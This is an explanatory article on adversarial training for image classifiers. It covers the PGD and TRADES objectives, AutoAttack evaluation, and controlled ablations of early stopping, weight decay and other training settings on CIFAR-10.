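# Which training ingredients made image classifiers more robust: the controlled ablations of adversarial training

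## How robustness is trained and measured, and what an ablation can show

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarial training teaches it to keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the image. If a network has had only ordinary training, an attacker can usually make it misclassify an image by shifting every pixel by an amount that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The largest change the attacker may make is the perturbation budget, written ε.

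*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training its standard form. The experiments were partly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes that is still the field's main benchmark. The trained network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% of images under the paper's hardest direct attack (its robust accuracy). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from the field's public leaderboard, and the best of them reaches 75.28% robust accuracy under a stronger attack, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Between these two results, researchers enlarged the networks, changed the loss functions, added training images and adjusted many smaller settings, often several at once. To find out what each change contributed, they run ablations, which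 are experiments that change or remove one ingredient and hold the rest fixed.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

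Here x is an image, y its label, f the network and S the set of allowed perturbations δ. In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, S contains every perturbation that changes each colour channel of each pixel by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, written as 8/255. The inner maximum is the attack on a single image, and the outer minimum is training the network on the perturbed images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

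$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

For example, a pixel value might be 100, with a budget of 8 and a step size α of 2. The attack begins at a random offset, say +7, which makes the value 107. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. If the gradient is positive, a brighter pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so the offset moves by the full step to +9. That exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces it to +8. A neighbouring value at offset −3 with the same gradient sign moves to −1 and needs no correction. The attack updates all 3,072 values of the image at once, then recomputes the gradient for the next step.

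For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps per image, then updated the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that this update reduces the outer loss if the inner maximum is exact and the function is smooth. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients.

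According to Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, which limits how many controlled comparisons researchers can run.

Zhang and colleagues proposed the main alternative objective, TRADES. They start from an identity. The robust error is the share of images that are either wrong already or wrong after some allowed change, so it equals the ordinary error plus a boundary error: the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term:

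$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the network's predictions with and without the attack. (Published versions differ in which prediction comes first.) At δ = 0 the two predictions are the same and the gradient of the KL term is zero, so the attack has to start from a little random noise. The KL term doesn't use the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

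The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, raising it from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61% and reduced clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%. A rise in robust accuracy in an ablation may therefore come with a loss of clean accuracy, and changing a single existing setting can produce both.

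Nearly every modern recipe also uses early stopping, weight decay and pseudo-labelling. During long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines while it keeps rising on the training images, which researchers call robust overfitting. Early stopping counters this by keeping the checkpoint (the saved weights) with the best robust accuracy on held-out images instead of the last one. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, with a strength that the experimenter sets. Pseudo-labelling adds unlabelled images to adversarial training, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier that was trained on the labelled set.

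Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and evaluates that copy. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, update it after every training step as

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With a decay rate τ of 0.995, each step contributes 0.5% of the new average, so the averaged copy reflects roughly the last 200 steps. Training still continues from θ.

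### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in S. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is generally intractable, so researchers report the share of images on which a particular attack failed. Perturbations that the attack did not try might still fool the network, so the reported number is an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network was 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

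Weak attacks inflate some models' robustness scores more than others, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The loss is a problem because its gradient depends on the scale of the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no decisions, but it moves the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because the attack can't get useful gradients from it. One published CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack,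 but only 40.22% under a set of more varied attacks.

That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built so that the user has nothing to tune. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that rescaling cannot affect:

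$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack runs a variant that targets nine chosen wrong classes in turn. Its remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's output scores and so works even where gradients are useless.

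Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. It also changed how the defences ranked. One with a reported 66.9% fell to 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of a plain adversarially trained network from Mądry's group, so its supposed improvement over that baseline was due to the attack used in the original evaluation.

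A new loss function can also make a network look more robust than it is, though to a lesser degree. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a variant loss that treats misclassified examples differently. Its accuracy was 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack but 60.63% under their stronger suite of attacks. An ablation that relied on PGD would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten points.

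RobustBench is the leaderboard that grew out of this work. Croce and colleagues fix the perturbation budget for each dataset (8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on the larger ImageNet) and run AutoAttack themselves on submitted models. They admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, make deterministic predictions and run no optimisation loop at prediction time, since defences that break these conditions mostly hinder attacks without removing the adversarial examples. The leaderboard also marks entries that used extra training data. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. A random search that doesn't use gradients should not succeed where attacks that use them fail. Croce and colleagues set that rule after a model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack dropped to 7.40%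 when they restarted Square Attack 30 times.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a recipe with several new ingredients beats the old one by six points under a reliable attack. Researchers commonly divide the gain among the ingredients in one of three ways, each of which measures something different.

An experimenter can start from the baseline and change one thing at a time, which measures what each ingredient does alone. Gowal and colleagues ran most of their study this way before combining the changes that worked best into a single recipe. An experimenter can also start from the finished recipe and remove one thing at a time, which measures what the recipe would lose without each ingredient. A third design adds ingredients in sequence and reports the accuracy after each addition. The increments sum to the total gain, but each one depends on which ingredients were already included.

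The measured effect of an ingredient can depend on which other ingredients are present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baseline has 50% robust accuracy, ingredient A alone raises it to 52%, ingredient B alone raises it to 51%, and the two together raise it to 56%. Adding A then gains 2 points without B and 5 points with B.

| Design (invented numbers) | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
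| Add one to the baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Remove one from the full recipe | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Add A, then B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Add B, then A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Average over both orders | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

Every row is arithmetically correct, but an author will report whichever ingredient was added second as the more important one. This happens because A and B interact. Together they gain three points more than the sum of their separate effects, and those extra points are counted toward the ingredient added second. Interactions can also be negative. If A and B both fixed the same problem, the one added second would appear to contribute almost nothing.

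The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint gain. Each ingredient's share is the average amount it adds across every order in which the ingredients could be added. The shares sum to the whole gain and don't depend on a choice of order. For two ingredients, the rule splits the interaction equally between them, which is a convention about fairness rather than a finding about the network. Someone deciding whether to drop A from the finished recipe should still look at the five points that would be lost.

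The Shapley value is hard to compute in practice because it needs the accuracy of every combination of ingredients, which means four training runs for two ingredients, 128 for seven and 1,024 for ten. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models, an unusually large number, but that would be enough to cover every combination of seven on-off choices only about once. Most published ablations therefore measure only a few of the combinations and leave the interactions unknown.

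### Noise, tuning and confounding

Even a single comparison can mislead, because training involves chance. The random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the attacks, so a different seed gives a different network. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times and obtained a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23%. If the ± is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs of the *same* recipe has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, and gaps of half a point will regularly appear by chance. Estimating an interaction between two ingredients takes four runs, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.46 points on the same assumption. Several reported effects of training tricks are smaller than one point, so a single run per setting often cannot establish them.

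Results sometimes vary far more between seeds. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, with identical settings and different seeds. In one pair, the first network had 20.27% accuracy under AutoAttack and the second had 10.42%. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the first had 24.41% and the second, whose gradients were masked, had 28.72%, so a researcher choosing between them by PGD would have kept the less robust one. Seven of ten runs at those settings had this problem, compared with none of ten when β was raised from 3 to 6. An average and error bar from two or three seeds would describe such behaviour poorly.

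Unequal tuning is a subtler problem. The inventors of a new method have usually spent weeks adjusting its settings, while the baseline runs with values from an old paper. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) note that people who propose a technique have a conflict of interest because they also control the baselines it has to beat. Their experiments concern ordinary training, but the same problem applies to adversarial training. They tuned one standard optimiser, AdamW, twice with 20 trials each, changing only the range of settings to search. For a common ImageNet network, the typical best error was 23.3% with the narrower range and 24.3% with the broader one, though both ranges looked reasonable beforehand. If the two runs had been labelled as different methods, the difference would have looked like a one-point improvement in method.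 Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning procedure is part of the method's definition. A fair comparison in their sense requires a tuned baseline, which is the simple method given the same search over settings as the new one.

Finally, a comparison is confounded when two recipes differ in more than the ingredient under study, as leaderboard entries often do. In the RobustBench paper's snapshot, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 66.56% robust accuracy and the third had 64.58%. The top entry used extra photographs and a 70-layer network, while the third used synthetic images and a 106-layer network. We can't tell from these two results how much of the two-point gap comes from the images and how much from the depth.

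Methods being compared often also differ in less visible training settings. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed the code and papers of 21 CIFAR-10 methods in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Training length ranged from 30 to 300 passes over the data, batch size from 32 to 256 images, and weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. Readers had compared the TRADES code and a later study of plain PGD training as two loss functions, but the two also differed in weight decay, in the random start of the attack and in how the network normalised its activations during the attack. Pang and colleagues found that these settings could change robust accuracy by about five points.

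Running every method in one codebase with the same training settings removes that confound, but it can reintroduce unequal tuning. The shared settings usually come from a recipe already tuned for one of the methods being compared.

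## Early stopping against two years of new methods

The length of training mattered a great deal, and published comparisons had not controlled for it. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained more than 75 networks and found robust overfitting on all four datasets they tried. They concluded that plain PGD training, stopped near its peak robust accuracy, matched almost every algorithmic improvement published since the work of Mądry and colleagues.

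### The learning curves

Their main experiment repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 training with a Wide ResNet, the usual network family for this benchmark. Researchers write its size as WRN-depth-width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version. The run lasted 200 epochs, or passes over the training images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack reached 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so it gave no reason to stop early.

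The training logs in the *robust overfitting* code repository (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) include a run in which a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained for 60 epochs before its learning rate dropped. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47.2% just before the drop, 51.7% one epoch later and 52.6% four epochs after that. After 50 epochs at the lower rate, it had fallen to 48.1%. Robust accuracy on the training images rose throughout, from 46.0% before the drop to 63.9% at the end.

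Rice and colleagues found the same decline on CIFAR-100, on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and on ImageNet. The final figures below are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
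| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

In the first three rows, the standard deviation of robust accuracy over the last five epochs was about 0.4 points, far smaller than the fall. On SVHN, where training began at a lower learning rate, robust accuracy started to decline before the first drop in the learning rate.

The ImageNet result needs more caution because Rice and colleagues resumed training a published network, and nobody could find the logs of its earlier training. Its robust accuracy first rose from 33.6% to 37.3%, then fell and fluctuated, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%, which didn't happen on CIFAR-10. Some of the 22.8-point drop in robust accuracy may therefore be due to unstable training instead of overfitting.

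How far robust accuracy falls also depends on the attack. When the budget limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value, it fell by only 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives CIFAR-10 curves for per-pixel budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. The decline is severe at the larger budgets and slight at 2/255, so early stopping should help less in studies that use small budgets.

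Because robust accuracy peaked right after the learning rate dropped, Rice and colleagues suspected that the schedule was causing the overfitting. They tried four smoother schedules, including a linear decline and a cosine curve. Robust overfitting appeared with all four, and none reached as high a peak as the abrupt drop. Robust overfitting also persisted in larger networks. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised the best robust accuracy to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy to 51.2%, still a fall of 7.0 points.

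Shortening the run did help in one case, when Rice and colleagues trained networks with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step and so greatly reduces the compute needed for training. Over 200 epochs, robust accuracy peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2%. With a learning rate that rose and then fell over 50 epochs, it ended at 46.8%. They had to choose the number of epochs carefully, because longer runs overfitted and shorter ones had not learned enough. A well-chosen training length can therefore have the same effect as picking a checkpoint afterwards, and a short schedule reported in a paper may be a form of early stopping even if the paper doesn't use the term.

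### Plain PGD training against TRADES

TRADES was the most prominent of the newer methods. It reached 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, almost ten points above the 47.0% of Mądry's network, and researchers generally credited the new loss with that gain. Rice and colleagues applied the same attack to the best checkpoint of their plain PGD training run and measured 57.7%.

Rice and colleagues then ran the released TRADES code for 200 epochs, changing only the learning-rate schedule. Robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%, so TRADES overfits as well. Zhang and colleagues had avoided most of this decline by stopping early. Their paper describes a run of 100 epochs, but their code stops after 76, one epoch after the learning rate first drops. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the best checkpoint came just after that drop. Mądry's PGD network had trained for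 200 epochs without early stopping, so the published comparison was between a TRADES network near its peak robust accuracy and a PGD network well past its peak.

Rice and colleagues also report results for both losses at both stopping points. They used their own version of the PGD attack, which is slightly stronger than the one in the TRADES code.

| Training loss | Best checkpoint | End of training |
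|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

Early stopping adds 8.2 points with plain PGD training and 5.6 points with TRADES. Changing the loss makes a difference of less than two points, with PGD training ahead at the best checkpoint and TRADES ahead at the end. The final TRADES figure of 49.4% may be about a point too high, because the paper lists the same figure beside peaks from both versions of the attack. Even with that correction, the stopping point would still have mattered much more than the loss in these runs.

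Early stopping doesn't explain all of the improvement over Mądry's network, however. Pang and colleagues pointed out that Rice's PGD training gave better results than Mądry's even without early stopping. Under the TRADES attack, the early-stopped network scores 10.7 points higher than Mądry's. If early stopping contributed the same 8.2 points under that attack, about 2.5 points came from other differences, such as stronger weight decay.

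### Other remedies for overfitting

Early stopping is an old and crude remedy for overfitting, and deep learning has several others. Rice and colleagues tried five of them on ResNet-18, with PGD training on CIFAR-10. Two penalized the size of the weights, using either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2, which amounts to weight decay). Two were forms of data augmentation: cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The fifth was semi-supervised training, in which half of every batch came from a pool of 500,000 extra photographs with pseudo-labels.

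| Remedy | Range searched | Robust accuracy at end of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | none | 53.1% (chosen checkpoint) | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³ | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty | 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 | 44.8% or 48.6% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | patches 2 to 20 pixels wide | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | blending parameter 0.2 to 2.0 | 50.9% | 53.7% |
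| Extra images with pseudo-labels | 500,000 images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Each row shows the best setting in its range. The L2 penalty has two values because two tables in the paper disagree, but both are well below the early stopping result.

None of the five methods, run to the end of training, did better than early stopping. With the weight penalties and cutout, the network mostly either still overfitted at weak settings or, at strong ones, closed the gap between training and test performance only by doing badly on both. Mixup came closer to stopping the decline, but its clean accuracy at the end was 76.7%, compared with 81.8% for the early-stopped network.

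The last column shows each remedy combined with early stopping. Mixup and the L2 penalty beat ordinary early stopping by 0.4 and 0.3 points, differences too small to distinguish from chance in single runs. The L2 result is also weak evidence about the best strength of weight decay, because the values tested were mostly a factor of ten apart and the ordinary early-stopping run already used the weakest of them, 5 × 10⁻⁴.

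Extra images were the exception, raising the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 6.5 points. But robust accuracy swung by almost ten points late in training, even after the training error had settled, so the average over the last epochs was no better than plain early stopping. The benefit appeared only at a well-chosen checkpoint. Rice and colleagues chose theirs using the test images, which inflates the result somewhat. Still, accuracy measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of only about half a point, so most of the swings were real changes in the network, and most of the 6.5-point gain should be real too. Each epoch with extra images also took as much computation as two ordinary epochs.

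These experiments tested each remedy alone or with early stopping, but not in other combinations. Researchers later found that augmentation did help when paired with weight averaging.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built on Rice's result in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. They tried to reduce the overfitting by smoothing what the network learns, partly by training it on another network's predictions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust overfitting disappeared in experiments where the attacker and the network no longer optimised the same loss. If that holds more widely, the decline comes from the usual training objective and can be avoided while still training against attacks. Robust overfitting remains a problem in ordinary practice, however, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls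 it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

### How fair the comparison was

Plain PGD training had no advantage in network size over TRADES, because its network was either the same size or somewhat smaller. Rice and colleagues describe their network as WRN-28-10 and say that Zhang and colleagues used the same one, but the TRADES paper gives WRN-34-10. Several of the released training scripts in *robust overfitting* also build Wide ResNets with 34 layers, so Rice and colleagues may have misstated the depth.

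TRADES and PGD training were not equally tuned in this comparison. TRADES used the settings its inventors had published, while PGD training used settings that Rice and colleagues chose, so the runs differed in weight decay and other details. Nobody had run a fresh search over the same settings for TRADES. Still, heavy tuning of the learning-rate schedule can't explain the PGD result. Rice and colleagues tried twelve variants of the schedule for PGD training on ResNet-18, but the best added only 0.7 points, and the Wide ResNet in the TRADES comparison used the standard schedule.

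The headline results may also be biased upward, because they use the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the *test* images. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint in the run. With only 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is too large for ranking neighbouring checkpoints but small enough for avoiding a decline of several points. They tested only one network on one dataset. If the bias is similar for the Wide ResNet, correcting for it would reduce the 1.1-point lead over the published TRADES result by about 0.2 points, and the two methods would still be roughly level.

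The claim about "virtually all" recent improvements has weaker support. Besides TRADES, Rice and colleagues cite methods based on logit pairing, feature denoising and matrix estimation, but they didn't retrain any of these with early stopping. Better evidence came in April 2020, when Croce and Hein tested the released networks with AutoAttack, a much stronger attack than the one in Rice's own experiments. According to the notes in *robust overfitting*, early-stopped PGD training ranked fifth overall on CIFAR-10 and first among defences without additional data, so no published method had clearly beaten a well-trained baseline with the same training images.

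That ranking doesn't measure what a newer method would add to the improved baseline. The repository has a section headed "No algorithmic improvements over PGD-based adversarial training", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Early stopping can explain why TRADES looked so much better than Mądry's network, but the TRADES loss might still have a smaller benefit, hidden by settings that suited PGD training better. Pang and colleagues later trained both methods with early stopping and the same weight decay, and TRADES performed better.

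## Training settings that papers had left uncontrolled

Weight decay was one of several settings that differed between TRADES and plain PGD training in those comparisons, and such mismatches were normal in the field. The 21 CIFAR-10 methods that Pang and colleagues reviewed differed in every one of these settings:

| Setting | Values among the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 × 10⁻⁴ in four, 2 × 10⁻⁴ in nine, 5 × 10⁻⁴ in eight |
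| Initial learning rate | 0.1 in fourteen, otherwise from 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Learning-rate schedule | abrupt drops in eighteen, the first between epochs 38 and 150; smooth curves in three |
| Batch size | 128 in eleven, otherwise from 32 to 256 |
| Early stopping of training | two |
| Early stopping of the training attack | two |
| Gradual warmup of the learning rate | two |
| Gradual warmup of the perturbation budget | two |

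Only three of the methods, Mądry's and two later ones that kept its values, have identical settings throughout. For almost any other pair, the published scores therefore compare training settings as well as methods. Researchers seem to have copied many of these values from earlier work instead of choosing them. Pang and colleagues suggest that the popular weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ goes back to Mądry's work, whereas 5 × 10⁻⁴ is common in deep learning generally.

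"Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" measured the effect of these settings by starting from those of Rice and colleagues and changing one at a time. Training lasted 110 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next. The paper trained a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10 with plain PGD training at a budget of 8/255. For each run, it used AutoAttack to test the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack (PGD-10). Because the starting settings were already strong, the experiments mostly measure how much a worse choice lowers robustness.

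### Weight decay

Of the settings they tested on which the 21 methods differed, weight decay had the largest effect.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy, WRN-34-10 | PGD-10, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 53.26% |

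Moving from the weakest to the strongest of these weight decay values raises the WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points. The figure of more than 7% in the paper's abstract is for PGD-10. Clean accuracy varies by less than 0.3 points, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on unmodified images would have had no reason to prefer one value. Pang and colleagues found that networks trained non-adversarially were similarly insensitive to weight decay.

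All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the gain from weight decay adds to the gain from early stopping. It is also larger than the roughly 2.5 points by which Rice's PGD network beat Mądry's for reasons other than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried no weight decay below 5 × 10⁻⁴, so they couldn't have seen how much the weaker values in common use reduced robustness.

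The schedule might have put weak weight decay at a disadvantage. With less decay, a network learns faster at first and starts to overfit sooner, so 100 epochs at the high learning rate could be too many. Pang and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, dropping the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting set in. Clean accuracy matched that of the network with stronger decay, but robust accuracy was still lower, so the timing of the drop alone doesn't explain the difference.

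The best strength for weight decay is less certain. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), includes a finer search on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10. With weak weight decay, robust accuracy on held-out images declined late in training. Strong weight decay prevented this but left the network fitting even the training images poorly. The best compromise was 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, which still left some robust overfitting.

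*Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a much sharper peak for a different architecture, DS-Net. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 49.69% at a weight decay of 4 × 10⁻⁴, 54.14% at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 49.69% again at 7 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing weight decay by a fifth would not be expected to lower accuracy by 4.5 points, and the other training settings may have suited 5 × 10⁻⁴ in particular. Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no difference between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. Weight decay can therefore have a large effect, but the size of the effect depends on the rest of the training recipe.

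### The other settings

Most of the remaining changes had much smaller effects. The table gives the difference in percentage points from the default WRN-34-10, whose accuracy is 86.07% on clean images, 56.60% under PGD-10 and 52.19% under AutoAttack. Ranges cover the variants that Pang and colleagues tried.

| Change to the default | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warmup | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
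| Budget warmup | +0.4 to +0.7 | −1.0 to −0.2 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| Other versions of SGD | +0.6 to +0.7 | −0.5 to −0.3 | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.1 to +0.1 | +0.3 to +1.0 | +0.5 to +0.8 |
| Training attack stopped early | +2.2 to +2.7 | −1.1 to −0.2 | −2.8 to −2.0 |
| Adam | −5.1 | −4.1 | −5.7 |
| AdamW | −5.4 | −6.3 | −6.4 |

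Warmup raises the learning rate, or the budget of the training attack, from zero to its usual value over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Every version of warmup scored slightly below the default under AutoAttack on both networks. The other versions of SGD also made no useful difference. They were Nesterov momentum and two forms of gradient centralisation, which subtracts the average from a layer's gradients before the update.

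These small losses probably don't mean the changes are harmful. Each network has only one default run, which serves as the baseline for every row. If that run happened to score 0.3 points too high, every alternative would look 0.3 points worse than it is. On the WRN-34-10, all ten variants of warmup, SGD and batch normalisation fell below the default by about half a point or less. Either a lucky baseline or a well-chosen default could produce that pattern.

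Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations using their mean and variance. In training mode it computes these from the current batch of images, and in evaluation mode it uses running averages stored during training. In adversarial training, researchers must choose a mode for the attack as well as for the weight update. Mądry and Rice used training mode for the attack, while the TRADES code used evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues prefer evaluation mode because, in training mode, every intermediate PGD step also updates the running averages, which then include statistics from partly completed attacks.

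Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack changed by between −0.34 and +0.24 points, rising for three architectures and falling for three. Evaluation mode therefore improved clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness.

The effect of batch size depended on the learning rate. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 images without changing the learning rate reduced the WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%. A larger batch means fewer weight updates per epoch, and a common rule compensates by multiplying the learning rate by the same factor. With that correction, accuracy was 55.49%. Varying only the batch size would therefore have overstated its effect, because most of the 6.4-point loss came from leaving the learning rate unchanged.

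The same problem may affect the results for Adam and AdamW, optimisers that adapt the step size separately for each weight. Pang and colleagues gave them an initial learning rate of 0.0001 but the same schedule of abrupt drops, and they limit their conclusion to that schedule. AdamW usually multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so if the weight decay setting stayed at 5 × 10⁻⁴, AdamW would have shrunk the weights about a thousand times more slowly per step than SGD did at a learning rate of 0.1. Weak decay could then explain part of AdamW's 6.4-point loss. The gap was larger in the DS-Net experiments, where Adam reached 40.76% and SGD 54.14% under the 20-step attack. Both results are good reasons not to put Adam into an otherwise unchanged SGD recipe, but neither measures how well a fully tuned Adam would do.

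### Two changes that mislead a weak attack

Early stopping can apply to the attack on each training image, rather than to training as a whole. PGD normally takes all its steps even after the network has misclassified the image. Pang and colleagues tested a version that stops soon after the first misclassification and allows more extra steps later in training. The network therefore trains on milder adversarial examples.

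The method raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, and most of the lost robustness doesn't show up under PGD-10, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. One of the three versions raised the WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 86.07% to 88.81%, and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points under PGD-10 and 2.4 points under AutoAttack. On the ResNet-18, the losses were 0.4 to 0.9 points under PGD-10 and 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack.

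Label smoothing changes the training targets. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1. Smoothing by 0.2 moves about 0.2 of that probability to the other classes, so training pushes the network less toward extreme confidence. On the WRN-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 53.00% with smoothing of 0.2. At 0.4 it fell to 52.71%, while accuracy under PGD-10 kept rising, to 57.63%.

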